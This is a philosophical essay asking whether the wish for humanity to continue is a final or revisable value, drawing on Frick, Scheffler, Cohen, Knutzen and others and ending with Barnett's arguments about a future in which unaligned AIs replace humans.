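# Is the Wish for Humanity to Continue a Final Value or a Preference That Could Change?

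## What does it mean to want humanity to continue for its own sake?

Many people want humanity to continue, but philosophers who write about human extinction disagree about what sort of wish this is. People may want humanity to continue because it sustains other things they care about, such as happiness, knowledge or the lives of their grandchildren. Or they may value humanity for its own sake, in which case no amount of happiness or knowledge elsewhere would fully make up for its loss. Whether the wish could change is a separate question. Human nature might make it permanent, or later generations might give it up, for instance if they came to think more highly of artificial intelligence (AI).

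Suppose humanity had two possible futures. In one, humans live on for another million years. In the other, the last humans, who chose to have no children, die peacefully of old age, and AIs inherit the Earth. These AIs are conscious and as numerous as the humans would have been, their lives go equally well, and their science and music are as good. Someone who wanted the human future only for the happiness in it has no reason to prefer it, and anyone who still prefers it must want something the AIs cannot supply. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett (2024) uses the term "human species preservationism" for the view that the survival of the species matters in its own right, apart from any impartial concern for welfare. Barnett finds this view unpersuasive. The survival preference is the wish that humanity continue, with or without a moral theory behind it.

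### Ends, means and ingredients

A thing has final value if people value it, or have reason to value it, for its own sake, and instrumental value if it matters as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions. Someone says it is good to help people in need. Asked why, they answer that it is good for those people's needs to be satisfied. Asked what is good about that, they might say that it brings those people pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that something just is good, and that thing has final value.

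The same questions can be asked about the wish for humanity to continue. Someone who wants humanity to continue so that science can continue, and wants science for the sake of knowledge, puts final value on knowledge and instrumental value on humanity. Someone who answers "I just want there to be people" has no further reason to give, and so puts final value on there being people. One person can give both answers, and many people probably would.

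Some things that people value for the sake of something else are not, strictly, means to it. Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, describes a man who values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, and not for anything the ring brings about. Tenen (2022), in *How Final and Non‑Final Valuing Differ*, adds the cup of sugar that a baker values for the sake of the cake, and the canary that a miner values as a sign of safe air. Total utilitarians, who want as much happiness in the world as possible, would value humanity much as the baker values the sugar, because future humans would experience the happiness themselves rather than be a tool for producing it. But the sugar still owes its importance to the cake, and the baker could use another sweetener. Similarly, in the choice between the two futures, total utilitarians would accept other beings in place of humans if there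 were as much happiness overall.

### Valuing humanity as one's own kind

Philosophers long treated "for its own sake" and "in itself" as two phrases for one idea. In his influential *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore advised readers to judge a thing's value by imagining it existing in complete isolation. Christine Korsgaard objected in *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983, reprinted 1996) that this confuses two distinctions. The first, between final and instrumental goods, is about whether a thing is valued as an end or as a means. The second, between intrinsic and extrinsic goods, is about whether a thing's value comes from its own nature or from something outside it. A thing can therefore have final value that is also extrinsic, because people can value it for its own sake on the basis of how it is connected to the world around it.

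Tucker collects the standard examples in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. Korsgaard's is a mink coat. People who want one will not accept a plastic parka instead, even if it is warmer, but nobody would think about coats at all if humans did not feel the cold. The best-known example, from Shelly Kagan's *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998), is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Kagan suggests that although the pen has long since served its purpose, destroying it would still make the world poorer because of the pen's history.

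In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) give examples of things people value for their own sake, including an original painting rather than a copy, a wilderness humans have never touched, and a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. A sceptic will say that admirers value the dress only as a means of feeling close to Diana. They reply that this longing may explain how the admirers' attitude arose without being what the attitude is about. Similarly, evolution or upbringing may explain why people care about their species, but they need not care about it as a means to anything else.

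Wanting humanity to continue because it is *our* species would seem confused under Moore's isolation test, which strips away relations such as being ours. Under Korsgaard's distinctions, it is an ordinary case of extrinsic final value, much like caring about a family because it is one's own. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, borrows from the English philosopher Bernard Williams to describe the attitude: whether humans or robots do the thinking and composing makes no difference from the point of view of the cosmos, but it matters to us because we feel kinship with our own kind. Toby Handfield likewise holds that the strongest reasons for prolonging the species are partial ones, arising from the particular attachments and projects of its last few generations.

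People can also value humanity for its own sake because of what it is like. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, defends the final value of humanity, and Finneron-Burns quotes the features that Frick thinks special: complex language, rational thought, a sensitivity to moral reasons, art, a sense of history. An AI might have all of these, so final value alone does not settle the choice between the two futures. Someone who values humanity for its capacities could come to value AIs for the same capacities, but someone who values humanity as their own kind has a reason that applies less easily to AIs.

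Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen show that human values are not all relational in this way just because humans do the valuing. Human attitudes might create humanity's value even though the features for which people value it are humanity's own. Similarly, the conventions of chess make moves legal, but the position on the board explains why a particular move is legal.

Tucker thinks that the familiar examples fail. Kagan says the pen matters because it was useful, and it was useful because of the good it helped to bring about. Tucker concludes that the pen's value derives from the value of something else and so is not final. Tucker argues similarly about the coat and about Diana's dress, which would not have the value it has if she had been a villain, and proposes that such objects have sentimental value. It is less clear how far the argument applies to humanity. Someone who cares about humanity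 because of the cathedrals and theorems it has produced values it in the same way that Kagan values the pen. But for someone who cares about humanity as their own kind, its value does not obviously derive from anything else, since belonging to a group is a relation and not a further valuable thing. Even if Tucker is right about both people, little changes in practice, because someone with a sentimental attachment to humanity would still choose the human future, and not for its usefulness.

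Final value can also be conditional, lasting only while something else is in place. Korsgaard allows that people value luxurious instruments, such as gorgeously enamelled frying pans, for their own sakes "under the condition of their usefulness". Kant, as Langton reads him, held that everyone wants happiness for its own sake and that happiness is good only when accompanied by a good will. Similarly, someone might want humanity to continue for its own sake, but only so long as human lives are not wretched. The absence of misery is then a condition of the wish, not its purpose, since an empty planet would keep misery lower than a populated one.

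### The removal test

One can test whether a preference is final by imagining that its object is no longer useful for anything and asking whether any preference remains. The choice between a human and an AI future applies this test to humanity. Both futures have equal happiness, population, science and art, and the people now alive live out their lives in either, so none of these is a reason to prefer one future. Unlike Moore's isolation test, which imagines a thing existing entirely alone, this test removes only humanity's uses and keeps its relations, so humanity can still be "ours".

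A preference for humanity to continue can seem final when it is actually instrumental, because it is hard to set aside every other reason for wanting humanity to continue. Samuel Scheffler argues, in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, that the imminent disappearance of the human race would threaten our ability to treat other things as mattering to us. If that is right, humanity's future benefits people alive today by giving their own projects a point, and a person might choose the human future for that reason without noticing it. Similarly, someone choosing between a future of humans and one of conscious, happy AIs may agree to imagine the AIs that way but still suspect that they feel nothing, and so choose the humans for the sake of happiness.

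Mistakes in the other direction are also possible. Tenen describes a cyclist who appreciates a racing bike for its sleek design, which makes it fast. If the bike were no longer fast, the cyclist might stop appreciating it, despite never having seen it as a mere means. A person who values humanity for its own sake because it is the species that discovers things could fail the removal test in the same way.

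Strong feeling is also a poor guide to whether someone values a thing for its own sake. Tenen points out that people scowl at a broken-down car they value only for transport. Refusing substitutes is no better a guide. In another of Tenen's cases, Candace loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. She values it only for her partner's sake, but no other ring will do. Conversely, some philosophers hold that pleasure is good for its own sake and that an equal pleasure can replace it without loss. So a person who would never accept AIs in place of humans might be refusing for someone else's sake, and a person who would accept them might still have valued humanity for its own sake.

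Tenen proposes looking at the reason behind the response. Roughly, someone values a thing non-finally if they want it to contribute to something else and are disposed to treat that want as their reason for, say, protecting it or seeking it out. So we can ask anyone who still prefers the humans after the removal what they want humanity to survive for. If they can't name anything, even after thinking about it for a while, they probably value humanity for its own sake.

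### Final does not mean fixed

A preference can be final and still change. It is final if a person wants something for its own sake rather than as a means to something else, and fixed if nothing could change it. People in love, for example, do not love each other as means, yet they can fall out of love. Preferences that are not final can also be either fixed or changeable.

| | Fixed | Revisable |
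|---|---|---|
| **Final** | Wanting to be free of agony. For humanity: an attachment to other humans that no argument or experience could shift. | Loyalty to a country, which an emigrant may lose. For humanity: an attachment to one's own kind that could widen to take in AIs. |
| **Instrumental** | Wanting air, for the sake of staying alive. For humanity: wanting humans to continue because only humans could ever be happy, supposing that this were true and everyone knew it. | Wanting a paper map until the phone works. For humanity: wanting humans to continue because they do the science, until AIs do it as well. |

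Even an instrumental preference, one that serves some other goal, can be impossible to change if people cannot stop wanting that goal and there is only one way to achieve it.

A preference can also be contingent, meaning that its holder might not have had it, and still be hard to change. A native accent is contingent because a different childhood would have produced a different accent, yet most adults could not lose theirs if they tried. Conversely, experience can change innate traits, which are those that develop reliably without learning. Evidence about where the preference for humanity's survival comes from therefore does not directly show how hard it would be to change.

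### What people value and what is worth valuing

The removal test shows, at best, what a person values, not whether the thing deserves to be valued. Langton gives several examples in which the two differ. A miser values money for its own sake, though money is good only for what it buys. A child values a tattered teddy bear that has no value at all. Penicillin was useful for millennia before anybody knew it was.

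Surveys and experiments can help show whether people value humanity's survival for its own sake, but deciding whether it is worth valuing that way takes argument. Even if every respondent in a poll valued it for its own sake, they could all be mistaken, like a miser who values money for its own sake when it is only worth having for what it can buy.

The questions are partly connected. On the "fitting attitude" analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Franz Brentano and others, a thing is good for its own sake if and only if it is fitting to value it for its own sake. However, some reasons for having an attitude have nothing to do with its object. If a demon threatened to torture you unless you valued him for his own sake, you would have an excellent reason to do so, but that would not make the demon any better. Similarly, if societies that cherished the human future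 turned out to be more peaceful, that would be a reason to encourage the attitude, but it would not show that humanity merits it.

### Which humanity?

People use "humanity" for at least five different things, which may all seem to be one thing until somebody imagines a future without human bodies:

- The people now alive. Nearly all of them will be dead within a century or so whatever happens, so wishing them long lives is not yet wishing humanity to continue.
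- The biological species *Homo sapiens*, which ends when its last member dies, as the dodo did.
- A line of descent. This could outlast the species, if our descendants evolved or altered themselves until they could no longer interbreed with people like us.
- A continuing culture. Frick, as Finneron-Burns reports, imagines generations that follow one another with no knowledge that earlier ones existed. The species survives, and much of what we mean by "humanity" does not.
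- Beings with humanlike minds or values, whatever their bodies or ancestry. Finneron-Burns quotes two philosophers of existential risk who lean this way: Nick Bostrom, who defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord, who would include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to.

Finneron-Burns tests these meanings on several cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves one man and one woman, who can feed themselves but cannot rebuild the population. In another, a virus robs everyone of the ability to reason. In a third, every human leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. *Homo sapiens* survives in all three, but Finneron-Burns thinks humanity does not. In a fourth, people upload their minds to machines, or conscious AIs take over, and science, culture and flourishing continue with no humans left. Bostrom and Ord could count that as survival,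 but Finneron-Burns counts it as extinction and defines humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing.

The definition matches a common reaction to the cases, but it builds much of what people find valuable about humanity into the meaning of the word. It therefore implies that a planet of eight billion miserable people would contain no humanity. The requirement of human bodies, which determines the verdict in the AI case, rests only on the feeling of kinship that Finneron-Burns takes from Williams, so a reader who lacks that feeling has no reason to accept the requirement.

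In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) makes the meaning of "humanity" depend on why one cares about its survival. Those who want to conserve an existing thing of value should look for bodies and minds like ours, and may have to exclude descendants who have become radically alien. Those who care about which values govern the future should worry less about resemblance and more about whether each change could be ratified. Mogensen adds that these distinctions hardly matter in the near future, when humanity in every concrete sense is likely to survive only if *Homo sapiens* does. This point is weaker if machines with humanlike minds arrive soon.

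Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, notes that some views that count human extinction as a terrible loss become pro-extinctionist when "humanity" is defined narrowly. A transhumanist who hopes that posthumans will replace us wants humanity to survive in the broad sense that includes posthumans, but may be content for it to end in the narrow sense.

A person can want humanity in one sense to continue for its own sake, and in another sense only as a means. Suppose a historian values human culture for its own sake, and wants the species to continue because nothing else can carry the culture. If AIs could read the archives and add to them, the historian would lose that reason for wanting the species to continue, but would still want the culture to. A grandmother might instead want her descendants to continue for their own sake, and value the culture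 because it helps them live decently together. Only the historian could accept a future in which AIs carried on the culture without humans, though both would give the same answer in a survey on whether they wanted humanity to survive.

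## What is the case for valuing humanity's survival as an end?

The best-known argument against letting humanity die out is that vastly more people will have lives worth living if humanity lasts another million years than if it ends this century, and that we should keep it going for the sake of their happiness. Mogensen separates this concern for future people's happiness from the wish to conserve humanity as an existing thing of value. Frick defends the wish to conserve humanity, and starts by looking for the weak point in the argument from future happiness.

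### The argument from additional lives

Frick calls it the Argument from Additional Lives, and finds early versions in Jonathan Glover, Gregory Kavka and Derek Parfit. In outline it goes like this, with "other things being equal" understood throughout:

1. The longer humanity survives, the more people will ever have lives worth living.
2. The more people ever have such lives, the better the world is.
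3. We have moral reason to make the world better.
4. So we have moral reason to keep humanity going.

Frick disputes the second step. Many people think that adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, which the philosopher John Broome calls the intuition of neutrality. A couple who decide against a third child, for example, do not seem to have made the world worse. Frick explains this by treating wellbeing as valuable on the condition that somebody exists to have it. Similarly, we have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make more promises just so that we can keep them.

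Broome argues that the intuition that adding people is neutral leads to contradictions. If "neutral" means "exactly as good", then adding a person at wellbeing level 3 leaves the world exactly as good as before, and so does adding the same person at level 5. The two enlarged worlds must then be equally good, even though the second is better for the added person and worse for nobody. Frick avoids this by holding that the enlarged worlds are incommensurate with the original, meaning they are neither better, worse, nor precisely equal.

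Broome next objects that this kind of neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a policy makes everyone alive slightly worse off and also adds some new people with decent lives. The harm is bad and the additions ought to make no difference, so the policy should make the world worse. But if the additions make the worlds with and without the policy incommensurate, the policy may not make the world worse. Frick answers that a plausible version of the intuition need not avoid greediness. Anyone who thinks that new births can never offset a harm will find that hard to accept. But Frick needs only a wide range of additions to be neutral, not all of them, because that is enough to undermine the second step.

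Even if the second step is true, it supports survival only indirectly. Knutzen (2023) points out in *Unfinished Business* that anyone who simply wants more good lives should prefer a universe that lasts one crowded generation to one that lasts a trillion, if the shorter-lived universe contains more good lives.

### Frick's argument from final value

Frick's alternative, the Argument from the Final Value of Humanity, makes no claim about how many people there should be:

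1. Humanity has final value.
2. If a thing has final value and can last when people look after it, then responding properly to its value includes wanting it to last and being disposed to help it last.
3. Humanity can last when people look after it.
4. So we have moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

Frick supports the first premise by pointing to humanity's special capacities and by comparing humanity with natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, which many people already value for their own sake. The second premise is about what it means to value something. It would be odd to say that you treasure a language and then not mind when its last speaker dies. Following a point Korsgaard made in conversation, Frick limits the premise to things that can last, since nobody who loves a concert wants it to go on forever. Frick suggests that we savour things like concerts but cherish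 things like languages, species and people.

Frick's argument gives no reason to maximise the population because the value belongs to humanity and not to each additional human. Someone who treasures Welsh wants enough speakers for conversation and literature to thrive, but need not want a billion of them. Similarly, the number of people matters only so far as humanity needs enough of them to survive in good condition. Frick writes that we have reason to want humanity to flourish, not to see that it "grimly soldiers on". One can therefore be neutral about whether any particular couple has children and still think it would be terrible if nobody did.

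The second premise is more vulnerable. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, gives the example of chalk drawings on a pavement. Some are beautiful, and we could perhaps preserve them for centuries, but we have no reason to. So something can be valuable for its own sake and able to last without giving anyone a reason to preserve it. Frick's defenders need to explain why humanity is more like a language than a chalk drawing. The most likely explanation is that the artist expects the rain to wash the drawing away, while nobody has identified a point at which humanity ought to stop.

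### How much misery could humanity's value outweigh?

Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, admits that views like Frick's are more attractive at first sight, but argues that we should prevent extinction only because future lives would be good. If people would otherwise go on having children forever, and all of those children would have unavoidably miserable lives, it would be better for the present generation to be the last. Frick can agree, because Frick thinks the reason to preserve humanity gives way when lives are not worth living. But if any value humanity has in itself does not outweigh endless misery, Fanciullo asks how much misery it does outweigh.

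In one milder future, every life is just barely worth living, and in another, every life falls just short of that. Presumably the first is better than extinction and the second is worse. We could turn the first future into the second by changing one life at a time. If only welfare counts, the future stops being better than extinction at the midpoint, where the good and bad lives balance. If humanity also has value of its own, the future should remain better than extinction past that point.

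The point at which extinction becomes better than survival could come as soon as total welfare drops below zero. Fanciullo argues that humanity's supposedly great value would then affect the choice only when good and bad are exactly balanced, so it would be worth no more than the difference between one barely good life and one barely bad one. The point could also come later, such as when bad lives outnumber good ones by a million, but then it is unclear why the threshold should be one million rather than two million.

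One reply is that the comparison with extinction is imprecise. Neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius, and one more paper by Einstein would not have made him so. Perhaps futures just past the midpoint are likewise neither better nor worse than extinction. Fanciullo answers that at some later point they must become definitely worse, and nobody can say where that point is either.

The first half of this argument seems too quick. Humanity might have great value as long as life is good on balance, and none otherwise, just as people cherish a beautiful frying pan only while it is useful. Such a value would rarely decide a choice between extinction and a bleak future, but it could greatly affect how much comfort to give up now to make extinction less likely. Awkwardly, a very large value would vanish when a single life went from barely good to barely bad.

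The second half applies to almost any attempt to weigh different kinds of value. Nobody can say how many headaches saving a cathedral would justify, but few people conclude that cathedrals matter only for the pleasure they give. Fanciullo's own midpoint is also only as precise as the line between a life worth living and one that is not. Fanciullo concedes that there may be a right answer we cannot find, and claims only that our inability to find it should make us suspicious.

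### Cohen's conservatism

Frick's second premise is close to a more general idea of G. A. Cohen's. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) describes a bias in favour of keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen, who was on the political left, meant this as a view about value, not party politics. He thinks that a museum curator who melted down a fine bronze statue without regret to make a slightly better one would be treating the old statue as a mere container for beauty, as if nothing were lost in replacing it.

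Cohen argues that we can value a thing beyond the amount of value it contains, either as the particular valuable thing it is, like the statue, or for its special relation to us, like a grandfather's watch. Cohen adds more briefly that we should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to our wishes. All three ideas apply to humanity. A follower of Cohen could object to replacing us with a somewhat happier species because humanity is a particular valuable thing, because it is ours, and because we should accept it as given. The bias is not absolute, so a large enough improvement could still justify the exchange.

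Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, doubts that the bias can be a matter of existing things having extra value. Suppose the old statue is worth 10, plus a bonus of 3 because it exists, and the new one would be worth 12. The museum should keep the old statue, because 12 is less than 13. But if it makes the exchange anyway, the new statue will exist and get the bonus as well. The museum will then have a statue worth 15 instead of 13, and everyone who opposed the exchange should be pleased. To fix this, Bader suggests that existing things have a status we must respect. On this view, replacing something does not make up for failing to respect it, just as a birth does not make up for a murder.

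Even with that repair, the principle favours whatever already exists. Neanderthals could have used it to argue against being displaced by our ancestors, and a species that displaced us could use it to argue for its own survival. The principle therefore gives us a reason to keep humanity that doesn't depend on humans being special.

It is also unclear how much Cohen's examples support his view. According to *Conservatism Reconsidered*, our judgments about them fit standard theories of value as well as they fit his, although a different case, involving "mirrored histories", does favour Cohen. Nebel asks why we should regret losing a valuable thing beyond regretting the loss of its value. If you lost one of Princess Diana's dresses and got another that was just as valuable for the same reason, it is not obvious that you would have much to regret.

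Nebel himself argues that we should preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when survival is good *for that thing*. This principle works well for people, but whether it works for humanity depends on whether humanity has a good of its own, beyond the good of individual humans. Finneron-Burns observes that people tend to talk about humanity as if it were a corporate entity, independent of its members. Nebel is willing to say that things can go well or badly for ecosystems and friendships, and if so, they could go well or badly for humanity too. If only sentient beings have a good, as a stricter view holds, Nebel's principle applies to every living person but not to the species.

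### Scheffler's doomsday and infertility scenarios

In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler asks how people would react if they knew humanity was about to end. In the doomsday scenario, you will live a long life and die peacefully, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. In the infertility scenario, which Scheffler takes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years, and the people now alive will be the last. The infertility scenario is more revealing because nobody dies early.

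Scheffler predicts that many people would lose interest in much of what they now do if they knew that no one would come after them. Cancer research, safer buildings and political reform would seem less worthwhile, and perhaps writing novels and studying history would too. Scheffler is less sure about reading, music and good food, but suspects that even these would give less pleasure. Most of us carry on happily knowing that we and everyone we know will die. If we could not carry on knowing that no strangers would come after us, then in at least one respect their existence matters more to us than our own survival.

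Losing heart at the prospect of human extinction would not show that we value humanity's survival as an end. Cancer researchers would lose heart because the patients they hoped to help would never exist, so their work would lose its purpose in an ordinary way. Listening to a record this evening is different, because its benefits do not lie in the future. If we stopped enjoying that too, humanity's future would be a condition of other things mattering to us, but we might still not value it as an end, much as an actor may need an audience without performing for its sake. The best evidence that people value survival as an end would be someone who had no projects that depended on humanity's future, enjoyed the record as much as ever, and still grieved that humanity would end.

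The predictions are also guesses. In a commentary published with Scheffler's lectures, Harry Frankfurt wrote that much of what we care about, including music, would still matter. If Frankfurt is right, the effect may be mostly limited to projects that aim at future results, and we can learn much less from the scenarios about what we value.

Scheffler's later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), gives four kinds of reason to care whether humanity survives, and they do not all make survival an end:

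- Reasons of interest: our own lives go better if humanity has a future, because so much of what we do depends on it for its point.
- Reasons of love: many of us love humanity, and want what we love to survive.
- Reasons of valuation: we value things such as science, music and friendship, valuing them includes wanting them to last, and they need people to carry them on.
- Reasons of reciprocity: future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for part of the meaning of our lives.

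Love comes closest to valuing humanity for its own sake. Reasons of interest instead appeal to humanity's survival as a condition of a good life now, and reasons of valuation appeal to it as necessary for other things we care about. Nebel objects to the idea that our reasons to preserve things depend on our attachments. You may care nothing for opera or your neighbour's children and still have reason not to let them perish. Scheffler's book partly answers this objection because, according to Fanciullo, it also allows for reasons that come from the value of humanity itself and hold whether or not anyone is attached to it.

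Another difficulty is that humanity will end whatever we do. Handfield, in *A good exit*, notes that the stars will eventually burn out and leave too little energy for life. If our activities needed an endless line of successors, they would already be pointless, yet few people feel that they are. Handfield proposes that our projects need people to continue them for a substantial but finite time after our deaths. This saves the argument, but it then gives us a strong reason only to want humanity to outlive us by some generations, and little reason to care whether it lasts one million years or two.

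### Unfinished business

Scheffler's arguments are mostly about preserving what we have. Knutzen observes that they would apply equally if culture never developed any further. Knutzen develops a different thought, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett expressed in 1978: "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon". Humans took roughly a million years to get from one kind of stone tool to the next, but only about 350 years to get from discovering cells to editing genes, and it would be a pity to stop now that progress is so much faster.

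Knutzen distinguishes perpetuation-value, the value of keeping something going, from progress-value, the value of getting closer to completing a worthwhile task. Knutzen assumes that art has no goal that it gets closer to. Science does have a goal, a systematic understanding of nature, so humanity can leave it unfinished. The goal must be worth reaching, since nobody has reason to finish a pointless task merely because they have started it. It also can't be purely moral, because justice gives us a reason to treat any people who exist fairly, but no reason to make sure that people exist.

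To show that this is distinct from welfare, Knutzen imagines humanity choosing between a long future with little discovery and a shorter one in which it reaches its full cultural potential. The average person is equally well off in both, so the longer future contains more total happiness. Many people would still find the shorter one more meaningful.

Knutzen's answer to the most serious objection is only partly convincing. If thousands of people held lamps in a pattern that would look beautiful from space, but nobody ever saw it and none of them got anything out of it, their effort would be pointless. A long series of discoveries that made no one better off might be pointless too. Knutzen replies that scientists pursue something worth having, that taking part gives meaning to their lives, and that people can care about the result. But someone who thinks that only welfare matters could count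 the meaning and the caring as forms of welfare. The reply therefore depends on its first point, that understanding nature is good whether or not it benefits anyone.

If the argument succeeds, it shows that the achievement has final value and that humanity's survival is a means to it. The argument would also stop applying once the work was done. Knutzen accepts this, and offers unfinished business as one reason among several to regret extinction. People who love humanity, by contrast, would not expect their reason for wanting it to survive to disappear once physics was complete.

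### Is extinction bad only for the people it harms?

Some philosophers think that the case against extinction rests mainly on the people who would live through it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues for this view in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it, and people can reject a principle only because of how it would affect some individual. People who never exist have no complaint about not existing, and the loss of civilisation is grounds for complaint only if it makes things worse for somebody. On this view, causing extinction is wrong because of the pain, early death and distress of the people alive at the time. If everyone freely decided to have no children, and the last generation lived contentedly, nobody would have acted wrongly.

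Many people feel that even this peaceful ending would be terrible. A contractualist can agree, because contractualism covers only what we owe to one another, not everything that matters. We do not owe it to anybody to save a beautiful canyon that no one will ever visit, but we might still regret its destruction. A contractualist could likewise agree with Frick that humanity is worth valuing for its own sake, but would still reject his claim that this value gives us a moral reason to preserve it.

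James Lenman's *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), as Handfield describes it, compares our dismay at imminent extinction with the dismay of a couple who had planned to have children and learn that they cannot. The last generation would see its hopes and projects cut short, which is a misfortune. But some generation has to be the last, so Lenman sees no obvious reason, from an impartial point of view, why extinction should come later rather than sooner.

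Handfield replies that postponing extinction would still benefit the generation that would otherwise have been the last. It harms nobody in the same way, because the new last generation would not otherwise have existed. One could also object that we don't think the timing of a person's death is unimportant just because everyone must die. Lenman could answer that a later death gives the same person more life, whereas a later extinction gives life to different people. That answer holds unless a longer life could be better for humanity itself, as it might be on Nebel's broader view.

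Handfield's reply also has a limit. It applies however badly the extra generations fare, unless their lives become so bad that creating them harms them. Handfield argues that the longer humanity lasts, the more likely conditions are to become so bad that, considered impartially, it would be better for no more people to be born. The people alive then would still have their own projects and attachments, which would give them a strong reason to have children anyway.

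## What is left of the preference if AIs carry civilisation on?

If an asteroid destroyed the Earth, human happiness, human science and the human species would end together. Someone who dreads this could be dreading any of the three losses, so their dread reveals little about what they value. The choice between a human and an AI future separates these losses. If the AIs are moral patients (beings whose interests matter for their own sake), and their lives and science are as good as ours would have been, only humanity is sure to be missing.

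Many people's first objection to being replaced is that the AIs might kill them. Torres separates this worry from others by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state of no humans existing. On "equivalence views", such as Finneron-Burns's contractualist one, extinction is bad or wrong only because of the suffering and early deaths in the process. Equivalence theorists, including Torres with some qualifications, would see nothing bad in humanity dying out because a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, had used good philosophical arguments to persuade everyone to stop having children. On "further-loss views", the absence of humans is an additional loss, often a much greater one. Pro-extinctionists think the absence would be an improvement, though most of them condemn killing anyone to bring it about.

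Torres focuses on a superintelligence that has no moral value of its own. If AIs do have moral value, they could make up for many of the further losses. They could be happy in our place and finish the science that Knutzen would hate to see abandoned. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would be a "second death" for everyone who had already died, since nobody would remember them, but AIs could read our archives. Hans Jonas valued humans as the only beings known to take moral responsibility, and perhaps AIs could take it too. Someone who still objects must either doubt that AIs would really do these things or care that it is humans who do them.

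### Barnett's three perspectives

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett takes three moral perspectives on "unaligned" AIs, which do not share human preferences. From each perspective, Barnett estimates the value of delaying advanced AI and of alignment work, which tries to make AIs share human preferences.

| Perspective | What matters | Alignment work | Delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
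| Total utilitarianism | Welfare over all time, whoever has it | Unclear, perhaps neutral | Unclear, perhaps neutral |
| Human species preservationism | The survival of the human species | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI poses a real risk to the species |
| Concern for people alive now or soon | Those people's lives and preferences | Clearly good | Probably bad if the risk of extinction is below about one in three |

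The last two perspectives both favour AIs that leave humans alive, but they differ on delaying AI, because people alive now may need the medicine it could bring. Barnett gives the example of making extinction one percentage point less likely by postponing a cure for ageing by a century, during which billions of people would die. A preservationist could accept that delay, but the people who died waiting would lose far more than they gained.

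Barnett later considered a shorter pause of ten years, during which about 68 million people might die each year. The total of 680 million is 8.3% of the people now alive, so people alive today would lose more than they gained if the pause only reduced the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. This calculation gives no weight to future people and assumes that AI would otherwise have saved everyone who died, which is a very optimistic assumption. Someone who expected the pause to reduce the risk by ten percentage points would reach the opposite conclusion.

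In 2025 Barnett applied the same reasoning to the usual case for delay among effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The usual case holds that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, so making one even slightly less likely is worth more than getting advanced AI sooner.
2. This is true of an asteroid that ends all complex life, because no civilisation would follow.
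3. AIs that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of their own.
4. Impartial utilitarians give the welfare of those AIs as much weight as equal human welfare.
5. Nobody has shown that an AI civilisation would contain much less welfare than a human one.
6. So impartial utilitarianism does not support the usual case as it stands.
7. Concern for people alive now does not support it either, unless the risk is high.
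8. So the usual case relies on human species preservationism, which Barnett regards as speciesist.

Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could defend the case by arguing against the fifth step, but says few have tried in any detail. The last step is a claim about what advocates of delay really think, and Barnett's evidence is several years of conversations and reading, not a survey. This step also follows only if the three perspectives cover all the likely motives. They leave out, for example, a historian who values the species only as the carrier of human culture.

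### Would the AIs feel anything?

Utilitarians who measure welfare by experience would see no value in a civilisation of machines that felt nothing. Barnett thinks such a civilisation is unlikely. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness has probably evolved more than once. Most theories of consciousness also explain it by the way a mind processes information, which a machine could copy, rather than by anything special about living cells.

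One critic, who works on AI alignment, replied that an evolved brain has to both learn and think, and that pleasure and pain may have evolved to make this possible. Developers usually train an AI by adjusting it from outside, so it can learn from a penalty without ever registering it in its thinking as something it might feel. The critic gave this explanation about a 20% chance of being roughly right, and admitted that the number was made up.

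Even if AIs feel nothing, they might still matter morally. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) points to theories on which a being can matter morally because it has desires that can be satisfied, or because it is an agent. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AIs without sentience could in principle count as persons under John Rawls's political conception of the person, which requires a sense of justice and a conception of the good. It might be wrong to destroy a world of such persons even though it would contain no joy.

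People who prefer humans only because AIs may feel nothing would have no reason to insist on humans if they became convinced that AIs were conscious.

### Would the AIs want anything worthwhile?

Conscious AIs could still fill the universe with things that nobody else would value. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggests that people who would be glad to see AIs inherit the world are thinking of them as children, when it would be just as accurate to picture an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising profit. Barnett answers that an AI might take conscious satisfaction in an odd goal, as people do in owning a luxury watch. He adds that AIs trained on human writing will probably absorb many human ideas about what is valuable.

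Another critic thinks most of the future's value will come from beings who deliberately set out to create it, and that Barnett is wrong to look for it in the ordinary pursuit of wealth and pleasure. Suppose a tenth of humans want to use vast amounts of computing power to create good lives, and the rest compete for status by buying land on Earth. That minority could buy most of the computing power cheaply, so a mostly selfish humanity would still produce an enormous amount of good. Unaligned AIs might not include such a minority.

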